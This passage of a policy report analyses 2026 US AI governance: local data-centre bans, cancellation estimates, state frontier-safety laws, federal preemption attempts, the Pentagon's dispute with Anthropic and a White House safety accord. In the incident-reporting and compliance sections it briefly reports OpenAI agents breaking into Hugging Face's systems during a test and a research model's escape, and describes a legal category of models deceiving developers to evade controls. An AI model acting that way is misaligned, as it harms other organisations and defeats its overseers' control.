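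Those voters were also unlikely to be typical. Residents' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list in September (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*), so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. A statewide poll by Ohio Northern University, quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), found 55 percent against data centres in their communities, well below the 70 or 80 percent that many of the Ohio measures won.

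Organising did not take many people. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed 212 valid signatures and got 229, after going out again just before the deadline. The developer, Smartland Energy, had already withdrawn its request to rezone land for a $900 million project. The ban that followed was meant to stop the company or anyone else from trying again.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also punished three city commissioners by removing them in recall elections, and voters in Urbana removed their mayor. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was far lower, the money bought very little, as Culpepper's theory predicts for an issue that voters can see and care about.

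Lindblom's theory that officials give way because they need investment explains events in Loudoun County, Virginia, less well. The county has more than 230 data centres, which supply about 39 percent of its budget. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there and filed plans in July 2026 to build four more on it. By October it had agreed never to build data centres on the site, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relies on the Washington Post and Fortune. Amazon will develop most of the campus for housing and other uses, give the county 25 acres and pay $5 million into its housing fund. A county with so many data centres can do without another, so a poor town deciding on its first would be a better test of Lindblom's theory.

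New limits mostly affect projects that do not yet have permission. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects approvals a developer has obtained. It adds that existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face less new competition. An AI company that secured its sites early could therefore gain from a ban that hurts a rival still looking for sites.

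### Statewide pauses

More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned data centres or imposed a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building them. If only a few towns do this, a developer can look for a site in a nearby town. A statewide moratorium closes off far more land, but governors have to weigh local anger against investment across the state.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide pause of its kind according to Jefferson Public Radio. Ohio campaigners seeking a state constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts missed the July deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures. Montminy reports that they are now aiming for November 2027.

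In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, paused new data-centre connections to the power grid during an energy audit. The pause is more surprising because, as Slade and colleagues note, he had earlier offered the industry incentives to come. The audit concerns only whether Texas has enough electricity.

A company can avoid the grid by generating its own power. Many of the largest are doing so, usually with gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). A moratorium on approving and building data centres would be much harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised to impose one immediately.

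Companies kept leasing data centre space in the meantime. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) cites figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk showing that they leased a record 18 gigawatts of capacity worldwide between July and September. Three of the four busiest markets were in Texas. Demand was therefore still very strong when the pause began, but the leases are not evidence that the pause failed, because some were probably signed before it or covered sites that already had power.

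### How much construction did opponents stop?

Several organisations track data centre projects that meet local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, using public records and local news. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports figures from the firm Relae, which also counts only cancellations. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025 as $156 billion.

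| Period in 2026 | Compiled by | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | About $130 billion | 75 projects blocked or delayed |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | $68 billion | 45 projects blocked or delayed |
| July to September | Relae | $64 billion | 16 projects cancelled |
| July to September | Heatmap | About $130 billion | Cancellations after sustained opposition |
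| January to September | Heatmap | At least $260 billion | Cancellations after sustained opposition |

Heatmap's total for the same three months is twice Relae's. The two may have found different projects or valued them differently, since developers disclose costs for only about 60 percent of projects. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments formally refused seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

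Heatmap puts the 2026 spending of the largest US technology companies on data centres and AI at more than $800 billion, or about $600 billion over nine months. As a rough comparison, the $260 billion in cancellations in those nine months equals about 43 percent of that spending.

The effect on construction is much smaller, because developers spread the cost of a project over several years. If these projects would have taken four years to build, cancelling them removes about $65 billion of spending a year, or 8 percent of the $800 billion total for 2026. If half of them are built elsewhere, the loss is 4 percent. The losses would accumulate if opponents kept forcing cancellations at this pace. The comparison is rough because the 2026 total includes spending outside the United States, while some of the cancelled projects belonged to smaller developers.

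Double counting is also a problem. Suppose a developer wants to build one $10 billion data centre and applies in three towns, two of which refuse. A tracker could record $20 billion of cancellations even though the developer built everything it wanted in the third town. Adding Data Center Watch's figures to Heatmap's might also count the same project twice, once when opponents delayed it and again when the developer gave up.

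Other errors make the totals too low. Heatmap leaves out some of the projects stalled by state moratoriums, and nobody can count the projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

Opponents may also get credit for stopping projects that would have failed anyway, since a developer who cannot get electricity for five years has little reason to fight a hostile council. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centres due to open in 2026 would be late. Sightline attributed the delays to shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition.

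### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

The argument that limiting data centres would slow AI is that companies need enormous computing power to train a frontier model and to run agents that do research on the next one. With fewer data centres, their models would improve more slowly, giving safety researchers and legislators longer to prepare. Senator Bernie Sanders made a version of this argument in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium so that democracy could catch up with the technology. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have since introduced a bill to impose one.

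A shortage of data centres has an advantage over a voluntary pause because it affects rival companies at the same time. It would still affect them unevenly, since some have secured far more computing capacity than others.

How long local refusals delay an AI company depends on whether they cause a one-time shortfall in computing power or keep slowing its growth. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year. If refusals leave it 10 percent short of its plan, it reaches the planned level a little under two months late. If they instead stretch each doubling from 12 months to 18, it takes three years to reach the level it would have reached in two. The cancellations of 2026 look more like the first case. A moratorium across several large states might produce the second, unless companies found ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

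Local opposition may only push data centres elsewhere, although moving is getting harder. Loudoun County's refusal did not stop Amazon from building in other places, and Atlanta's rise shows that the centre of construction can shift. But The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* describes a planning freeze in Scotland and a protest in Seoul that had lasted 172 days by mid-August. The Straits Times article *The great data centre slowdown has begun* predicts that the AI boom will survive, but "more slowly and expensively". If companies respond by building mainly in countries where residents cannot object, voters will lose this means of constraining them.

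A shortage of computing power, like a slump, could make a company less careful, because safety research needs the same computers that the company uses to serve paying customers and develop new models.

Local governments could in principle attach safety conditions when they approve data centres. A state might refuse a grid connection to any company that had not passed an independent audit of its safety practices. None of the 41 November measures set such conditions. They dealt with land, power, water and money, understandably, since a town of 9,000 people has no means of judging whether a model is dangerous. Trahan reads the results as a demand for rules on AI, but the safety rules she proposes would all need a separate federal law.

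In October Donald Trump urged developers to pay communities or individual residents a "dividend" in return for their support. Residents have turned down generous offers before, as in Menomonie. But if large enough payments persuade them, construction will resume and the companies will test and release their models as they did before.

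## State laws on advanced AI and the attempts to block them

A state, unlike a small town, can require a company that builds an AI model to explain how it tests for danger, and can fine it for lying about the results. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law of this kind, while Congress had passed nothing similar. California and Illinois also barred their cities from writing their own rules on how frontier companies manage catastrophic risk.

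### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million of computing power to train.

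Before training such a model, a company would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the company would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the company could not have released the model.

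"Unreasonable" is vague, but the bill listed factors for courts to consider when judging whether a company had taken enough care. One was whether the company's safety protocol was worse than those of rivals with comparably powerful models. This would have given Amodei's race to the top some legal force, because a company that fell behind its rivals on safety would have had a weaker defence in court.

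If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the fines could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages or asked a court to order the company to stop.

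ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes Wiener calling the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments the large companies had already made. Most of those companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, won several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill.

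Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting.

### What survived in SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. It took effect in January 2026. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill far more in the duties it places on companies than in its coverage. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it has the same narrow focus on big models that Newsom had given as a reason for his veto.

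After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key parts of their report, so their advice may have persuaded him. But SB 53 also left out the duties that companies had fought hardest. The title of the California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents a safety law as good for business. Lindblom would expect this of a governor whose state depends on the industry's investment.

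The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it keeps models from being stolen and how it uses outside testers. But the law sets no minimum for any of these, so a company that seldom uses outside testers can say so in its framework.

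This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises a specific test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test, but it could hardly break the law if it had promised only to "consider appropriate testing". SB 1047 would have discouraged vague promises, because a court could have compared a company's protocol with a rival's better one.

When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

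SB 53 does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require developers to be able to shut one down. It also lacks the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required, and the checks by cloud companies on customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in less than 18 hours.

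### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. The original bill would have required companies to publish a redacted safety protocol and allowed the attorney general to read the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

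The rewrite, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the original text with a version close to California's. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) explains that it replaced a threshold based on computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue, and reduced the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the required frameworks and release reports are now identical to California's. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the financial stakes "modest" and says the state's new regulator will have less power than the bill's sponsors wanted.

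The legislature passed a strong bill in public, and six months later the governor and a few leaders settled its substance in private. This is roughly how Culpepper would expect a technical law to develop.

New York, however, did create a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write detailed rules under the law, so it could make the law more demanding without another vote in the legislature. A large company may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid a share of the office's costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. But few voters will follow the office's rulemaking as the companies will.

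Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. From January 2028, a large company has to hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the company can forbid copying or note-taking. The company has to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

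The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises that before each release, the company will spend two weeks testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor checks that the testing lasted two weeks, but does not have to decide whether that is long enough. The company also chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

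Companies and advocates helped write these provisions. Capitol News Illinois reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and barred private citizens from suing under the act.

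Two California bills concern AI auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for developers who obtained a certificate. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors, with rules to keep them independent of the companies they check. On 1 December 2026 Trahan wrote that California would soon certify the evaluators who work with frontier companies. Certification could keep out evaluators who are incompetent or beholden to the companies they check. Combining certification with protection from lawsuits is riskier, because it would give companies a reason to look for the most lenient certified evaluator.

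| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never (vetoed 2024) | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company disclosures 2027, frameworks and audits 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Main duties above $500 million revenue | Same as SB 53 |
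| What they must publish | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
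| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability | State could seek damages and court orders | State can seek fines | State can seek fines | State can seek fines; no private lawsuits under the act |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and Illinois restored the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also restored the audits. No state has restored the ban on release or the larger fines for larger models. SB 53 and SB 315 leave ordinary law in place, so someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence. A company's published framework might help the victim, who could point to a promise in it that the company broke.

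### Which incidents companies have to report

A short reporting deadline matters little if the legal definition of an incident covers few events. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a useful test of such a definition because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems but hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

The attack does not fit any of the first three of SB 53's four categories of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury.

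The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test the developer designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, so it is debatable whether this category applied. The company would have had a reasonable case that it owed California no report.

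It would have had a much weaker case under SB 1047. That bill covered any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted autonomously or technical controls failed badly, even if nobody was hurt. Illinois shortened California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but copied its four incident categories word for word, so state officials may learn of a disaster sooner but still never learn of a near miss. Trahan wants federal law to require near-miss reports, which would fill this gap.

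### Have the laws changed what companies do?

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to judge. By the statute's own account, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

In 2025, before SB 53 was in force, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and Musk's xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after release. SB 53 requires companies to publish the report no later than the release, so both delays would now be illegal. It also covers companies that would prefer to publish nothing. These changes are useful, but they mostly bring slower companies up to a standard that others had set voluntarily.

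The law has been less effective at holding companies to their promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary. Two months later it removed its promise to pause training from the voluntary policy and published its reasons. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove it if the company published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

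In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. It said OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it called its own wording ambiguous. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court because only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

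No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. Companies may have complied, the attorney general may not have looked hard for violations, or an investigation may still have been under way. Outsiders cannot yet tell which, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

The most valuable new information from SB 53 may be in reports that the public cannot see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The September escape at OpenAI involved a research model, and companies increasingly use unreleased models to help build the next ones. A company has little commercial reason to tell the government about dangers in products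 it has not yet sold. If the summaries are candid and somebody competent reads them, this requirement probably constrains companies, though it gives the office no power to stop anything.

Otherwise, the leading companies' voluntary measures went beyond the law. No state requires the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September, or the pause in OpenAI's training. The promises came two months after Illinois enacted its audit law, but the law was unlikely to be the main reason for them, since its audits don't start until 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that companies consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Trial audits in 2027 by companies that have so far avoided outside evaluators would be much better evidence that the Illinois law had an effect.

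### Attempts to override the states

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 they added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to that year's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill with the ban included, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

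The margin of the Senate vote to remove the ban exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter there, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn worried that the ban would cancel state laws protecting children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. It would also have cancelled any state law on catastrophic risk. Frontier safety laws therefore survived partly because the ban threatened other laws that voters found easier to understand.

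According to Trahan, the White House then tried to put the same ban into a defence bill. When that failed, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. According to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

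A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the laws stay in force unless an agency takes further action or a court rules against them. The federal government could argue that a state law interferes with trade between states or conflicts with federal policy. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling weakens the first argument. It upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. The second argument is hard to make when Congress has not passed a law on the subject.

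The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but spare those on child safety. This is shrewder than the ten-year ban, because it would separate laws like SB 53 from the popular laws that had protected them in the Senate.

None of these attempts had removed the three state laws by December 2026. A bill that only bans state AI laws has little chance of passing the new Congress, but Republicans could still demand preemption in exchange for their votes for a federal safety law.

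### One national rule or several state ones

Companies complain that they cannot build one product for the whole country if fifty states regulate it differently. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes New York's law as "another unique state standard", mainly because of the 72-hour deadline. Registration rules also differ, with New York requiring a new disclosure statement every two years and Illinois every year.

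The complaint is weak so far when applied to the frontier laws. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states. A company can write one framework for all three and report every incident within 72 hours. The extra cost is small for a firm with more than $500 million in revenue. Trahan notes that the companies have not fled, since many of the world's leading ones are still in California.

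The companies have a better argument about which level of government should make the rules. A developer cannot easily train one frontier model for Illinois and another for Texas, so it will tend to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Voters in Texas then live under rules that Illinois legislators wrote. These rules also affect national security and competition with China, which are normally federal matters. Future state laws may also be less alike. If one state required a company to publish the details of a dangerous capability and another required it to keep them secret, the company could not obey both.

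Newsom said that states have to act "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If Congress preempts state laws without passing its own, companies are left with no rules. The state laws also allow for a federal replacement. California can accept a federal system for reporting incidents if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's. Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits.

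In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This matches its objection to SB 1047 two years earlier, and OpenAI may sincerely want the same rules to bind its rivals. But a company that only wanted weaker rules could make the same request, expecting Congress to pass a mild law that overrides state laws.

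These motives differ in whether a company would accept a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states demand more, or insist on a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law as a ceiling, companies could truthfully say that they had accepted mandatory national rules, but they would also have escaped the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

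## The White House as regulator and customer

A president can pressure AI companies without waiting for Congress to pass a law. He can order agencies to use powers that Congress granted long ago for other purposes, buy a company's products or stop buying them, and call its chief executive to the White House. Between them, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have done all of this since 2023. But the next president can easily undo what a president does without Congress by signing an order.

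### Biden's reporting order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but one short part directly affected AI companies by requiring the Commerce Department to collect reports from them on the most powerful models.

A president cannot impose a new duty on a private company by executive order alone, so Biden needed a law that already gave him the power. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies. One section lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department had mostly used that section to survey manufacturers.

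The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California's legislature later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model might help somebody design a pathogen. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at the 40 percent of full speed that real training runs might manage.

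The order required a company to tell the government if it was training or planning to train such a model, how it protected the work from intruders, and who held the model's weights. The company also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. In particular, it had to report whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop, found ways to break into software, or could copy itself. Because companies had to report planned models, officials could learn of a model many months before its release.

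Officials could do little with what they learned. A company that reported alarming results had met its obligation and could release the model the next day. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully refused to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, or up to a year in prison, a serious penalty for their managers.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. The order made part of that promise compulsory and extended it to companies that had not made it. But the reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them led a company to change a model.

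Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had run a pilot survey and, in September 2024, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because to repeal one an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review.

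Some earlier measures survived. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute, which agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Trump's officials kept the institute but renamed it and gave competitiveness more weight in its mission. The computing threshold also survives in California law.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also press a company as its customer, as the Defense Department has done by demanding fewer limits on a model. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In July the company signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case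 over Pentagon decision*.

In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. The two sides also discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, but those talks failed.

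The dispute became public in February 2026, when Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company formal notices designating it a supply chain risk. The designation allowed the Defense Department to remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The court ruling now in force still allows the rest of the federal government to use Anthropic's products.

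The ban on contractors threatens much more of Anthropic's business than the lost sale itself. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer does a fifth of its work for the Pentagon. It may legally use Claude for the rest, but it would have to keep two groups of engineers on different AI systems and prove to the Pentagon that they stayed apart. It may well drop Claude altogether, and Anthropic would then also lose the business that the ban allows.

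Hegseth had issued two designations under different procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, ruling that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of military work, so the California ruling has brought Anthropic little practical relief so far.

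The Washington court split two to one. The law it applied covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a company manipulates its own model when it trains the model to refuse a task. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They held that its motives did not matter, because the law depends on what the company does.

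Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Anthropic is asking for a rehearing, so it has reason to describe the ruling in the most alarming terms, and a later court could read it narrowly. But the worry is reasonable for AI, since frontier companies generally train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. The majority's reasoning contains no obvious exception for refusals that nearly everyone wants.

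The department also has a fair argument. A military cannot plan around a tool whose maker might disable part of it during a war, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what the armed forces may do. That is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to restrict what contractors buy, unless contractors' use of Claude poses the same danger.

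The pressure partly worked. By its own account, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, though it may have done so just to win more business. It kept the last two even after the government punished it. The department did not ask Anthropic to test its models less or weaken its safety framework, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about long-term risks such as loss of control. But it shows that a government can use purchasing to remove a company's safeguards. A government could also use purchasing to add them. For example, a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents.

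Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The ban remains in force, which gives contractors more time to settle on another company's model.

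### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company's chief executive signed a safety agreement with Trump at the White House. The agreement followed the Hugging Face attack and calls from heads of AI companies for a slower pace. Trump had spent September dismissing warnings about AI. At an event with technology executives that month, he described the race with China as having a winner and a loser, according to McQue.

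The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is one page long. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. They agreed to put four things in place:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
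2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives reports from both.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. A company that signed and then did nothing would face no fine, but Trump has other ways to hurt a company that embarrasses him, as had just happened to Anthropic.

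The four commitments are sensible, and the promise to stop models from breaking into other systems addresses what happened at Hugging Face. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves, and no official has to approve the result. Culpepper expects business to get its way at obscure, technical stages like this one.

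The accord also calls for relatively little from the companies that had already done the most. It accepts an "auditor or evaluator", and Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators. If either company uses those evaluators to comply with the accord, Trump will not have changed what it does on that point. An auditor at Meta or xAI would be better evidence that the accord had changed a company's behaviour.

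### Clayton's task force and the trade commission

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and formerly ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. He has no background in the technology industry. He succeeded David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser and left the post earlier in the year.

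Clayton has enforcement experience. During his three and a half years at the SEC, the agency brought more than 2,300 cases and won over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He also knows how outside auditors examine a company's books, a process the accord loosely imitates. But Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes his approach at the SEC as largely pro-business, apart from his cases against the young cryptocurrency industry.

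His instructions are to keep the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that a country in the lead can better handle the technology's dangers. In September he had rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists some of the task force's other members, including Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office and a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped pay for the campaign against strict AI rules.

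The task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This could bring in reports of near misses that state laws do not cover. However, companies can decide what to include, and the accord does not let the task force penalize omissions. The task force's own report, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, is due in the first half of February 2027.

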